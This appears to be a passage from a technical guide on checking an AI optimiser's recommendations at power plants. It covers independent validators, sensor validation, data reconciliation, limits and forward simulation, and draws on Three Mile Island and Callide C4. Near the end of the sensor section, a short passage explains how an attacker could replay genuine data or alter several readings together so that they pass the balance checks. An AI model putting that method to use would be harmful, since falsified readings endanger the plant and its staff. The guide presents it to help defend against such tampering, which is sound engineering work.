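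All of these figures describe hardware. The share could be much higher for an AI and a checking model trained on the same data, because anything missing from the data is missing for both. A plant can make a rough estimate by counting how many of its past sensor faults and modelling errors would have misled both the AI and the proposed check.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

A check can also reject good advice. Suppose again that 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, and that a check catches 90 percent of the errors but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good advice. Out of 10,000 recommendations:

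- 100 are wrong, and the check rejects 90 of them.
- 9,900 are good, and the check rejects 495 of them.
- The check therefore makes 585 rejections, of which 90, or about 15 percent, are right.

The check rejects nearly all of the AI's bad recommendations and only a small share of the good ones, but good recommendations are so much more common that most of its rejections are wrong. Improving the AI makes an even larger share of the rejections wrong. If only 0.1 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, fewer than 2 percent of the same check's rejections would be correct.

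At a plant that receives 50 recommendations a day, the check would reject about three of them daily, but only about one rejection every two days would be justified. Each rejection takes time to investigate, and operators would usually find nothing wrong with the recommendation. After a few weeks they would probably start overriding rejections without investigating, and the check would then stop very few of the errors it detects.

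A second, different check can help separate the bad recommendations from the good ones that the first check rejected by mistake. Suppose it is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, and the plant runs it only on the 585 recommendations that the first check rejected. It will reject 81 of the 90 bad ones and about 25 of the 495 good ones. About three-quarters of the recommendations that both checks reject are therefore bad, a high enough share for operators to take a double rejection seriously.

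This leaves 479 recommendations that the first check rejected and the second accepted, including 9 bad ones. The plant could let them all go ahead if they are in the automatic tier, where a mistake wastes only a little fuel. If a mistake could crack a rotor, the change should wait until someone has worked out why the checks disagree, even though about 98 percent of these recommendations are good.

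A second check helps only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If both checks use the same faulty sensor, they will tend to reject the same good advice, so rejection by both is little more evidence against the advice than rejection by one.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Two power plant accidents, neither involving AI, show what happens when operators rely on a misleading indicator or when safeguards depend on the same equipment.

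The first began shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel was still producing heat and needed cooling water. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the water kept escaping.

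According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent a valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light wasn't an independent check, because it would have shown the same thing whether or not the valve moved.

Other instruments indicated that the valve was open. The drain pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. Pressure in the cooling system was falling. About ten minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, where the escaping water was collecting. All of these readings resulted from the open valve and did not depend on the signal to close it.

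The operators had reasons to discount some of this evidence. The drain pipe normally ran at close to 200°F because one of the valves leading to it leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. By tolerating the leak, the plant had made one of its best independent checks much harder to read. Another gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, so the operators wrongly concluded that the system had too much water. They cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission found that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

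The operators also had too many warnings to deal with. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A check that usually rejects good advice helps operators as little as an alarm that is always on.

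The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. By then the plant had lost more than a third of the water in its cooling system, and the reactor core was badly damaged.

After the accident, regulators called for every plant to show the position of these valves in the control room, according to the NRC's *Task II.D*. One method uses sensors that work like microphones. EPRI explains that engineers attach them to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping, where they pick up the noise of escaping steam. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports that, in tests on six types of valve, the sound level was 100 to 1,000 times higher with the valve open than with it shut. Because the sensor responds to the steam itself, it can reveal an open valve even when the controls have sent the signal to close.

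An AI system can mislead operators by reporting that the control system has accepted a new setpoint. This message confirms that the command arrived, but it doesn't show that the steam temperature has changed.

### Callide C4, 2021

The second accident happened on May 25, 2021, at Callide C, a coal-fired power station in Queensland, Australia. Unit C4 lost its direct-current (DC) supply while staff were bringing a new battery charger into service. Power stations use DC, normally backed up by batteries, to run protection and emergency equipment when the main supply fails. The unit also lost its main alternating-current supply.

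When the unit lost DC power, its protection system could not disconnect the generator from the grid, and the emergency pumps could not supply oil to the turbine's bearings. The ordinary oil pumps had stopped when the main supply failed, so the grid kept turning the generator like a motor while the bearings ran without oil. Both safeguards depended on the same DC supply, although they were nominally separate.

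Create Digital reports that four technical faults combined over 34 minutes, and that the turbine and generator were a total loss. Someone later found a 300-kilogram piece of metal in the roof. Nobody died, but the unit did not return to service until August 2024. The forensic engineer Sean Brady, who led the external investigation, also blamed how the operator, CS Energy, managed major hazards. Another company, Callide Power Trading, later had to pay a civil penalty of A$9 million.

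CS Energy's *Callide Unit C4 recovery* lists the changes that followed. The company improved the generator protection at Callide C and the DC supplies at both Callide C and Kogan Creek, another of its power stations. It also revised its procedures for electrical access and for assessing operational risks.

An AI and its validator can depend on the same support equipment even if they use different data and methods. For example, they might run on one server or receive readings through one network switch. If the server fails after the AI has sent a recommendation, the validator can't reject it. The control system should therefore make a change only after the validator explicitly approves it. If the system treats a missing response as approval, a power failure could let a bad recommendation through.

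### A test for any proposed check

Before a plant relies on a check, an engineer who did not design it should answer five questions:

1. **Where do its readings come from?** Trace each reading back through the database, network and wiring to the instrument, and mark everything that the AI also uses.
2. **How does it reach its answer?** Find out whether it uses the same training data, equations or simulation as the AI.
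3. **Who set it up?** Find out who chose its limits and calibrated its instruments, and whether the same people did this for the AI.
4. **What happens if it stops working?** Switch off its power and its network connection on a test system, and confirm that the proposed change waits.
5. **Does it catch a planted error?** On a copy of the plant's data, lower the steam temperature reading by eight degrees, as a faulty thermocouple would, and see whether the check rejects the resulting recommendation. Then run it on a few hundred past recommendations that turned out well, and count how many it rejects.

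The second model in the thermocouple example is not an independent check on the readings, because it gets them from the same instrument and the same database as the AI. The plant could still use it to catch calculation errors, but would need another check for bad readings. A second thermocouple with its own wiring would be better, if it was calibrated by a different person from the one who calibrated the first and the validator reads it without going through the AI's database.

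## Checking the turbine measurements

When two thermocouples disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The simplest tests for a bad reading take a few lines of software and check one reading at a time. The most powerful tests use the laws of physics to compare readings from instruments all over the plant. The plant should run these tests on the exact values the AI used and hold back any recommendation that depends on a failed reading.

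### Tests on a single reading

A range test rejects values that the plant could not produce, and its limits can change with operating conditions. *Gas turbine temperature sensor validation apparatus and method*, an expired patent on Google Patents, describes software that checks the thermocouples in a gas turbine's exhaust. The exhaust of a running turbine should be hotter than the air leaving the compressor, so the software rejects any exhaust reading below that air's temperature or 400°F, whichever is higher.

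A rate-of-change test rejects jumps that are too fast to be real. In *MKV Combustion Monitor High Spread Trip on one T/C Fail High*, a thread on the engineering forum Control.com, a user describes an exhaust thermocouple whose reading rose to 2,046°F in three seconds while the others stayed within 15°F of one another. The turbine's controller left out the highest and lowest readings when it averaged the exhaust temperature, but its combustion monitor included them and tripped the turbine. An AI could have the same weakness if it takes raw values from the plant's database while the controller uses filtered ones, so engineers should find out which values the AI gets.

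A frozen-signal test flags readings that are too steady. If a steam temperature normally varies by half a degree a minute but hasn't changed even in its last decimal place for ten minutes, the transmitter or the network has probably stuck. The test should run on the live signal because many plant databases save space by storing a new value only when the reading has changed enough, which can make a working instrument look frozen.

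A thermocouple that reads 992°F in steam at 1,000°F passes all three tests. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) lists other errors that can leave a reading looking normal, including flow-meter drift, slow temperature sensors and sampling delays. Detecting these errors requires a second source of information.

### Three sensors and the middle reading

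With three thermocouples in the same steam pipe, the control system can use the median (middle) reading. In this table, the actual steam temperature is 1,000°F.

| Readings (°F) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 992, 1,000, 1,001 | 997.7 | 1,000 |
| 1,000, 1,001, 2,046 | 1,349 | 1,001 |
| 992, 993, 1,000 | 995 | 993 |

In the first row, the median keeps the thermocouple reading of 992 from misleading an optimiser. The median also remains usable in the second row, where an extreme reading badly distorts the average.

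In the third row, a common-cause failure makes the median seven degrees too low. An additional alarm for any thermocouple that differs from the median by more than five degrees would be useful in the first row, because the plant could repair the bad sensor before a second one fails, but in the third row it would flag the only working thermocouple.

If one of the three sensors is out of service and the other two disagree, there is no middle reading to use. For steam temperature, the plant could use the higher reading and block any recommendation to raise the setpoint, because overheating does more lasting damage than running slightly cool.

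The software needs the individual readings to do any of this. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) describes a power plant gas turbine with sixteen thermocouples around the blade path. Analogue circuits combine their readings into three averages. If one of five thermocouples in a group reads 80 degrees low, the group's average falls by 16 degrees, and the average alone doesn't show which sensor is at fault or whether the gas has really cooled.

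### The ring of exhaust thermocouples

Gas turbines have a ring of thermocouples around the exhaust, and operators use the pattern of temperatures to judge the health of the combustors. *On Accurate and Reliable Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Combustors* (2019) calls this standard practice and gives the example of a turbine with 27 thermocouples for its 27 combustion chambers. An odd reading could mean a bad thermocouple or a real combustion fault, which call for very different responses.

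The patent's software distinguishes a real temperature streak from a faulty thermocouple by checking neighbouring sensors. A plugged fuel nozzle leaves a cold streak in the gas, and a clogged cooling hole leaves a hot one. If the thermocouples are close enough together, any such streak will cover more than one of them. When one reading is far below the average, the software checks the sensors on either side. If those are also outside their limits, it sounds an alarm and shuts the turbine down. If they are normal, it rejects the low reading and keeps the turbine running.

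The Control.com post *GE Frame 9E Gas Turbine Exhaust Thermocouple TTXD_12 Low Value* reports that one of a turbine's 24 exhaust thermocouples read 383°C while its neighbours read 518°C and 515°C. The gap exceeded the allowable spread of about 118°C, but the other 23 readings were within about 10°C of each other. A cold streak would probably have cooled at least one neighbour too, so the thermocouple or its wiring is the more likely cause. The low reading would lower a plain average of all 24 by nearly 6°C, which an optimiser could treat as room to burn more fuel.

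A reply in another thread, *Gas Turbine High Spread*, states the rule more strictly, saying that in a true combustion fault the most extreme readings must come from adjacent thermocouples. But adjacent thermocouples can also fail together. When Carl, a user of the forum Eng-Tips, asked why three had dropped at the same time, one reply suggested checking whether they were neighbours in the exhaust and whether they shared an input card or a loose connection. A plant can make a card fault easier to tell from a combustion fault by wiring neighbouring thermocouples to different cards. A card fault will then affect sensors scattered around the ring instead of a group of neighbours.

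Rejecting a reading should also create a repair job. ManualsLib's *Inspection and Maintenance Procedures*, a turbine maintenance manual, tells staff to investigate sudden or gradual temperature changes as soon as possible to check whether the readings are valid, and to replace faulty thermocouples as soon as feasible. Until a faulty thermocouple is replaced, the thermocouple ring has a gap where a real temperature streak is harder to detect.

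### Using mass balances to find a bad meter

The water that enters a boiler must leave as steam, drain or leak out, or stay and raise the water level. Operators can therefore check instruments in different places against one another, even if no two measure the same thing. Data reconciliation does this by adjusting the measurements, within their known uncertainty, until they obey conservation of mass and energy. A large adjustment is a sign that something is wrong.

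Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024), in *Flow Fusion*, set out the method for oil wells, though it works for any process. With one instrument for each quantity and balances that are simple sums, the reconciled values are:

x̂ = y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ay

The test for a gross error, meaning one too large to be ordinary scatter, uses this statistic:

γ = (Ay)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay)

The symbols mean:

- y is the list of measurements, written as a column, and x̂ is the matching list of reconciled values.
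- A is a table of the balances, with one row for each. An entry is 1 for a flow in, −1 for a flow out, and 0 for a flow that isn't part of that balance.
- Ay is the list of imbalances, which would all be zero if every measurement were perfect.
- Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the square of each instrument's standard deviation, and its other entries show how far the errors of two instruments move together.
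- ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse.
- γ is the size of the imbalance compared with what normal measurement error would produce.

If there is no gross error, γ follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. For a single balance, γ exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a boiler's feedwater meter reads 101 kilograms a second and its steam meter reads 97. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are unrelated. The imbalance is 4, its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, and so:

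γ = 4² ÷ 2 = 8

This is well above 3.84, and normal error would produce such a large value only about one time in 200. If the balance is right, at least one meter is wrong. The formula gives a reconciled flow of 99 for both, but the optimiser shouldn't use that figure, because if one meter is right and the other is out by 4, 99 is wrong by 2 whichever meter is at fault.

How much an imbalance matters depends on the precision of the meters. *Process Data Reconciliation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Langenstein and Jansky, 2003) gives the example of a pipe metered at 500 tonnes an hour that splits into branches metered at 245 and 250. The imbalance is 5 tonnes an hour, but each meter is accurate only to within 5 percent, so the test statistic is about 0.1 and all three meters pass.

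In the boiler example, the two meters each need an adjustment of 2, so the calculation can't show which one is wrong. A third measurement can. Steam flow into a turbine is roughly proportional to the pressure at its first stage, so suppose a separate pressure transmitter implies a flow of 100.5, also with a standard deviation of 1. The reconciled flow is now the average of the three, 99.5. There are two independent balances, γ is 9.5, and the threshold is 5.99, so the test still finds an error. The next step is to divide each adjustment by its own standard deviation, which is 0.82 here:

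| Measurement | Reading | Difference from 99.5 | Difference ÷ 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater meter | 101 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Steam meter | 97 | −2.5 | −3.1 |
| Flow from turbine pressure | 100.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Langenstein and Jansky's method treats an instrument as suspect when this last figure is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Only the steam meter falls outside those limits. Without it, the other two readings agree closely and give a flow of 100.75. A third reading of 99 would not have helped show which meter was wrong, because it lies exactly halfway between the two meters' readings.

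More measurements don't always show which one is wrong. Sjulstad and colleagues describe a Norwegian oil well with three separate estimates of its flow. One of them, from a simulation, repeatedly dropped to zero, which pulled the reconciled flow down so far that the test flagged the two good estimates as well. Extra rules then identified the simulation as the faulty source because it showed no flow from a well that was known to be open. Checks in a power plant can use the same kind of knowledge, such as which valves are open and which pumps are running.

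Testing many instruments also produces false alarms. Langenstein and Jansky describe a reactor model with 270 measurements. If every instrument were healthy and the plant tested each one against 1.96, about 13 would still fail. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes a way to limit false alarms in power grids. The software runs one chi-squared test on all the data and looks for the measurement with the largest standardised difference only if that test fails.

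### Losses, steady operation and other assumptions

The boiler calculation assumes that all the feedwater becomes steam, but boilers also drain off some water, called blowdown, to remove impurities. If 1.5 kilograms a second leave this way, the unexplained imbalance is only 2.5 kilograms a second, γ falls to 3.1, and both meters pass. Engineers therefore have to include every significant loss, along with the uncertainty of any loss they estimate instead of measuring.

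The calculation also assumes steady operation. While the water level in the boiler is rising, more water enters than leaves as steam, so the two meters can disagree even when both are right. The software could wait until load, pressure and water level have been steady for 15 minutes, then average the readings over that period. The test would then be least available during startups and load changes, when a bad recommendation may do the most harm.

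The standard deviations need as much care as the readings. If engineers had assumed 1.5 for each boiler meter instead of 1, γ would have been 3.6 and the check would have missed the fault. But if they use only the scatter in the recorded data, they leave out calibration errors, so the assumed uncertainty is too small and healthy meters fail the check.

In 2023 the NRC reviewed an EPRI proposal to use reconciliation to estimate a reactor's heat output. Its *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* sets eleven conditions, including that a plant must show that its balances are correct, that it took the measurements in steady operation, and that the instruments' errors are independent. The NRC points out that no known principle guarantees that a reconciled value is closer to the truth than the original measurement. It therefore asks for evidence from real data and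 a limit on how far reconciliation may move an important reading.

Caution matters because reconciliation often favours higher output. Langenstein and Jansky report that at one reactor, four readings from a single flow-measuring orifice averaged about 7 kilograms a second more than the reconciled flow. Reconciliation can reveal an error in a shared orifice, which a vote among the four readings could not have done, and this is a strength of the method. Across the whole plant, the reconciled figures put the reactor's heat output about 30 megawatts below the measured one, which implied that it could safely produce more. If the reconciled figures were wrong and the meters were right, raising output would have taken the reactor over its limit. Langenstein and Jansky's company works in this field, and their paper doesn't include an independent measurement that would settle which was right.

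The clearest success was detecting a drifting pressure sensor at another reactor. As the sensor drifted, the plant's total γ rose from its usual 70 to 300. The model had 123 independent checks, so γ should average about 123 in a healthy plant with correctly stated uncertainties. Engineers had probably overstated the uncertainties, since γ was usually only 70, and this would delay an alarm set at the textbook threshold. A plant can detect drift sooner by also comparing γ with the plant's normal value.

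### Estimating what no sensor can measure

The gas entering a modern turbine is too hot for a thermocouple to last long there, so engineers calculate its temperature from an energy balance. A simplified version is:

T = T₀ + Q ÷ (m × c)

T is the turbine inlet temperature, T₀ is the temperature of the air leaving the compressor, and Q is the heat that the fuel releases each second. The mass of gas flowing each second is m, and c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree. With air at 400°C, 400 megawatts of heat, 400 kilograms of gas a second and a c of 1.2 kilojoules, the estimate is:

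T = 400 + 400,000 ÷ (400 × 1.2) = 1,233°C

A full calculation would also include heat lost through the casing and the cooling air that bypasses the combustor. Like the boiler balance, it is valid only in steady operation.

To find the uncertainty, engineers change each input by one standard deviation and see how far the answer moves. These standard deviations are illustrative:

| Input | Standard deviation | Effect on the estimate |
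|---|---|---|
| Compressor air temperature | 2°C | 2°C |
| Heat from fuel | 1% | 8°C |
| Gas flow | 2% | 17°C |
| Specific heat (c) | 0.5% | 4°C |

If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(2² + 8² + 17² + 4²) = 19°C

The true temperature therefore has about a 95 percent chance of being within 38°C of the estimate. This is accurate enough to show that an AI's inlet temperature is wrong by 100°C, but not to check a claim that the turbine is 5°C below its limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from the gas flow measurement. Measuring that flow twice as accurately would cut the combined standard uncertainty to about 13°C, while a better compressor thermometer would make almost no difference.

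Nuclear plants estimate a reactor's heat output in a similar way, mainly from the flow and temperature of its feedwater. In an NRC example, a reactor is licensed for 3,500 megawatts, but its safety analysis has to assume 3,570 because the estimate has an uncertainty of 2 percent. If the plant can show that the uncertainty is only 0.6 percent, the same analysis supports a licence for 3,549 megawatts. Plants have usually reduced the uncertainty by installing better flow meters. Westinghouse, which sells reactor technology, says that a pilot using reconciliation is under way at Salem Units 1 and 2.

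For an energy balance to serve as an independent check, its gas flow reading should come from an instrument that the AI doesn't use.

### The standards and their current editions

VDI 2048, from the Association of German Engineers (VDI), covers data reconciliation. Part 1, *Control and quality improvement of process data and their uncertainties* (2017), covers the correction calculation for both normal operation and acceptance tests. Part 2 (2018), which has the same title, gives examples, especially for retrofits. Part 3, *Uncertainties of measurement during acceptance tests on energy-conversion and power plants* (2012), includes a combined gas and steam plant. Langenstein and Jansky used the 2000 edition, so engineers who borrow their formulas should check them against the current text.

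In the United States, ASME's PTC 19.1 covers measurement uncertainty in general. Its current edition is *Test Uncertainty* (2018), reaffirmed in 2024. PTC 22, also from ASME, covers performance tests of gas turbines, including their power, heat rate and exhaust flow. Its current edition, *Gas Turbines* (2023), adds a method for determining the exhaust's energy, flow and temperature.

PTC 19.1 is the wrong guide for setting a trip or other hard limit. The NRC notes that it combines constant errors, or biases, as if they were random, so biases of 3 and 4 degrees combine to 5. Adding them directly gives 7, which is safer when both could push a reading in the same direction. A recommended practice from the International Society of Automation is more cautious and warns that PTC 19.1 has a different purpose.

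### Checks at the machine

The tests so far all use data that has passed through the plant's electronics. Someone standing beside the machine can get readings that haven't.

A dial gauge on a pipe works mechanically, so a faulty transmitter, input card or database doesn't affect it. But it may share narrow tubing with the transmitter, and a blockage there would make both readings wrong, so a gauge with its own connection to the pipe is a better check.

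Portable instruments are useful if they are accurate enough to detect the suspected error. EPRI's proposal to the NRC suggests checking doubtful measurements in the field against instruments whose accuracy a laboratory has established. A thermometer accurate to 1 percent could be off by 10°F at 1,000°F, so it can't show whether a thermocouple is reading 8°F low. A calibrated probe accurate to 2°F could show this, if the steam pipe has a spare pocket for it. For the boiler, a technician could strap an ultrasonic flow meter to the outside of the feedwater pipe and use it as the third measurement.

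Vibration is harder to compare because many permanent probes measure how the shaft moves relative to its bearing, while a handheld instrument measures how the bearing's housing moves. The two readings will differ even when both are right, so the technician should compare the handheld reading with earlier ones from the same spot at the same load. If the permanent probe shows a sharp rise in vibration but the housing feels the same and the handheld reading matches last month's, the technician should check the probe before anyone acts on an AI's advice to reduce load.

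The person taking a field reading should write it down, with the time, before learning what the control room's screen shows, because someone who expects 1,000 is more likely to read a trembling needle as 1,000.

People also notice things that no instrument measures. In the Control.com thread about the 2,046°F reading, one engineer recalls a site with repeated exhaust temperature trips. Its staff insisted the highest thermocouple was fine because it always returned to normal afterwards. Inside the exhaust compartment, the engineer found that none of the thermocouples were properly clipped in place and some had rubbed through their metal sheaths. Hot gas was also leaking into the compartment, and the damper on a ventilation fan was closed.

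Field checks are too slow to do for every recommendation, and some have to wait for a shutdown because the equipment is too hot to approach. They are most useful when the automatic tests can't identify the faulty instrument, or before a change that could do lasting damage.

### Can a language model spot bad readings?

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* provides the most direct evidence on this question for power plants. The researchers used electric heaters and water loops to imitate a reactor. They gave GPT-4o the rig's readings as text, along with the rig's temperature limits and predictions from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. The model flagged faulty readings that the researchers had inserted, including negative flow rates and temperature inversions, such as water that seems to cool as it passes a heater.

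The study doesn't establish most of what a plant would need to know. It doesn't report how many faults the researchers inserted, how large they were, how many the model missed, or how often it raised an alarm over good data. A simple range test would always catch a negative flow, so that example doesn't show that a language model adds anything. The model was also poorly equipped to find a small error that looks normal, because it had no calculation tools and, in one test, the digital twin's temperature predictions were off by about 3°C on average.

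The study's account of the model's advice also needs some caution. The study credits GPT-4o with detailed steps for moving the control rods, but the reply it prints contains only general advice to adjust the rods gradually.

Research outside power plants gives some idea of how often language models misidentify sensor faults. Abboush (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, trained small language models to recognise six kinds of sensor fault on a simulated petrol engine. The smallest and largest models were both right 81.6 percent of the time, and another of similar size never learned the task. A larger model might do better, but an error rate of nearly one in five is too high to let a model decide alone which readings to trust. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes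 an earlier industrial benchmark on which both large and small models did poorly.

Zong and colleagues give the language model a more suitable job, which is to read the plant's documents in advance and work out what each instrument measures, where its signal comes from, and which other readings could independently support it. Without this information, two readings that agree closely could seem to confirm each other when one is simply calculated from the other. Conventional software then checks the live readings by predicting each one from the others and looking for one that disagrees while the rest remain consistent. If many readings shift together, the software treats the shift as a real change in the plant and makes little or no correction.

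Correcting readings this way reduced prediction errors by an average of 30.7 percent on real test data and 80.3 percent on data the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The gap suggests that artificial faults are easier to fix than real ones. A plant using this method should still show operators the original reading beside the corrected one.

### Errors that pass every test

The chi-squared test often misses small errors. In the boiler example, it would catch a steam meter reading 2 kilograms a second too low only about 29 percent of the time, because normal scatter would usually hide the error. It would miss an error of 4 kilograms a second about one time in five. More elaborate methods also have limits. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) describes a system for gas turbine engines that compares readings with several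 models at once. The smallest constant error the system could detect was 2 percent, and it took longer to detect than a larger one.

A test that uses only recent data will miss slow drift. A thermocouple that drifts eight degrees in six months moves less than 0.05 degrees a day, far too slowly for a rate-of-change test to detect. Software that keeps updating its baseline will accept each small change. The plant should therefore also compare readings with a fixed reference, such as the results of the last calibration.

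A balance can't detect errors that cancel out. If a shared calibration error makes the feedwater and steam meters both read 4 too high, the difference between them stays the same and so does γ. Adding an energy balance helps, because real extra steam should also have needed more fuel and produced more electricity.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Someone who knows the plant's balances can alter several readings together so that every sum still works, or replay an hour of genuine data from the previous week. Replayed data has realistic noise, stays within its limits and obeys conservation of mass, so it can pass all the automatic tests while the real plant does something else. Checking more balances means the attacker must falsify more readings, but it doesn't rule out the attack. The operator needs at least one important reading that arrives by a route the attacker can't alter, such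 as a colleague reading out a mechanical gauge over the radio.

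## Checking the proposed adjustment against limits and a simulation

A recommendation can be harmful even when every reading behind it is sound, because the AI's model or its objective may be wrong. The validator therefore has to test the proposed change itself. Its quickest tests compare the new setting with fixed limits, the size of the step with a maximum, and the time since the last change with a minimum. A forward simulation takes longer and predicts what the plant would do if the change were made.

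A proposal should have to pass every test, so that a good score on one can't make up for failing another. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, uses pass-or-fail gates for this reason.

### Fixed limits

A neural network trained to predict heat rate has no built-in information about what the boiler can withstand. Power Magazine's *Unlocking Power Plant Efficiency* explains that engineers add hard limits to the recommendation software after training, such as a maximum steam temperature, a minimum oxygen level for safe combustion and a maximum rate of load change. They take the limits from the manufacturer's specifications or from the range in which the plant has run well. The software then filters out or adjusts any recommendation that breaks a limit.

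Suppose the network proposes a steam temperature of 1,012°F and the limit is 1,005°F. Filtering discards the proposal, while adjusting lowers it to 1,005°F. Adjusting keeps some of the saving, but it can give a poor result when settings affect each other. If the network also proposed 2.6 percent oxygen and the minimum were 2.8 percent, the best permitted combination might not be 1,005°F with 2.8 percent oxygen, because the amount of air also affects the steam temperature. The optimiser should search again within the limits and recalculate the saving before the operator sees it.

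A predictive safety filter makes the adjustment automatically. As *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes it, the filter chooses the setting u that is closest to the AI's proposal a:

minimise (a − u)²

The filter chooses only from settings that a model predicts will keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a state the controls can hold indefinitely. If the proposed setting already meets those requirements, the filter does not change it. In advisory mode, the operator should see both the proposed setting, a, and the filter's output, u. An optimiser that proposes 1,012°F every hour may have a fault, and the operator would not see this if the screen showed only 1,005°F.

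A list of limits mostly covers one setting at a time, and a value that is safe on a normal day can be harmful during a fault. The Power Magazine article, by a consultant who works on such systems, therefore goes too far in claiming that the limits ensure any proposed change is safe.

### Step size and waiting time

A maximum step size limits how much harm one mistake can do before someone notices it. If the steam temperature setpoint can move by no more than two degrees at a time, going from 1,000 to 1,005°F takes three changes. If the tubes heat up more than expected after the first change, the operator can stop at 1,002°F.

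Small steps are useful only if the plant has time to respond between them. Otherwise, if the steam has barely warmed, the AI may treat that as evidence that its first change was too small and recommend another. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested AI supervisors on a simulated chemical plant whose eight control loops took 8 to 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change. In one version, the AI could make a new decision every 5 minutes, too soon for any loop to have settled after the previous one.

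Engineers can find the right wait by making a small change by hand and timing how long the slowest affected measurement takes to settle. If the steam settles in 10 minutes but the tube metal takes 30, the wait should be at least 30 minutes. With a limit of two degrees per change, a 30-minute wait allows at most four degrees an hour. The wait should also cover other settings that affect the same measurement. Otherwise, the AI could change the steam temperature and the burner angle a minute apart, and nobody could tell which one had caused a problem. Returning to the last proven setting shouldn't require a wait, since that would delay correcting a mistake.

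Recommendations also need an expiry time. A setting that an optimiser calculated at 400 megawatts may be wrong once output has dropped to 300. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, describes systems that withhold an expired action unless it passes the checks again. In a control room, the validator should repeat its tests when the operator approves the change, because the proposal may have been on the screen for 20 minutes.

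### Comparing the change with doing nothing

In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a drum that collects liquid was leaking, and an AI with no validator lowered the drum's level setpoint. The new setpoint was within its permitted range, but the controller then drew more liquid out of the leaking drum, and the plant tripped at about 23 minutes. If the AI had done nothing, the plant would have tripped at about 46 minutes.

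A forward simulation can catch this kind of error. The validator runs it in four steps:

1. Start a model of the plant from the current measurements.
2. Run it ahead with every setpoint unchanged.
3. Return to the same starting point and run it ahead with the proposed change.
4. Compare both runs with the limits and with each other.

The run with no change matters because a plant with a fault may be heading for a trip whatever anyone does. Suppose a change would delay the trip from 20 minutes to 40. A rule that rejects every change ending in a trip would reject this one, although the extra time might let the crew fix the fault. Vyas and Mercangöz tried two simulation checks that treat this case differently. One prefers a later trip to an earlier one. The other rejects any change whose simulation crosses a protective limit, and also any change that uses up too much of the safety margin. For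 an upper limit, the margin is:

margin = (limit − value) ÷ (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The validator finds the lowest margin in each simulated run, with and without the change, and rejects the change if it lowers that margin by more than 0.2. Suppose steam is normally at 1,000°F and the limit is 1,020°F. If the simulated temperature peaks at 1,002°F without the change and 1,008°F with it, the lowest margins are 0.9 and 0.6. The validator rejects the change because it lowers the margin by 0.3, even though neither run gets near the limit.

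The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Vyas and Mercangöz used 30 minutes. In a scenario with a failing hydrogen vent and no validator, the AI's repeated changes ended in a trip after about four hours. A 30-minute simulation of the early changes would have ended too soon to show it. Misra and colleagues have the plant's engineers set the period, so that the AI can't shorten it and leave out a delayed effect. No practical period is long enough to show boiler tubes cracking after months of slight overheating, so the model has to calculate how much tube life each change uses, or a fixed limit has to prevent the overheating.

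When a change is meant to save fuel, its predicted saving over making no change should also exceed the model's usual error. If the model's heat-rate predictions are typically off by 0.5 percent, a predicted saving of 0.1 percent does not justify disturbing the plant.

After a rejection, many systems let the AI try again. Vyas and Mercangöz allow up to four proposals for each decision. Retries can lead to a better answer, but they also give bad proposals more chances. If a validator misses 10 percent of bad proposals and its misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of four bad proposals gets through is:

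1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

A plant should therefore allow only one or two retries before passing the problem to the operator. Misra and colleagues count holding the current settings, asking someone to verify a reading, and escalating to a person as valid recommendations. This gives the AI an acceptable answer when it has no good adjustment.

### A reasoning model in charge of a simulated plant

In August 2026, Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC published an experiment that combined all of these checks and then removed them. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* describes a simulated chemical plant supervised by a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The simulation was the Tennessee Eastman process, which is based on a real industrial process and is a standard test for control systems.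 The simulated plant trips if the reactor's pressure or temperature, or the level in any of three vessels, crosses a hard limit.

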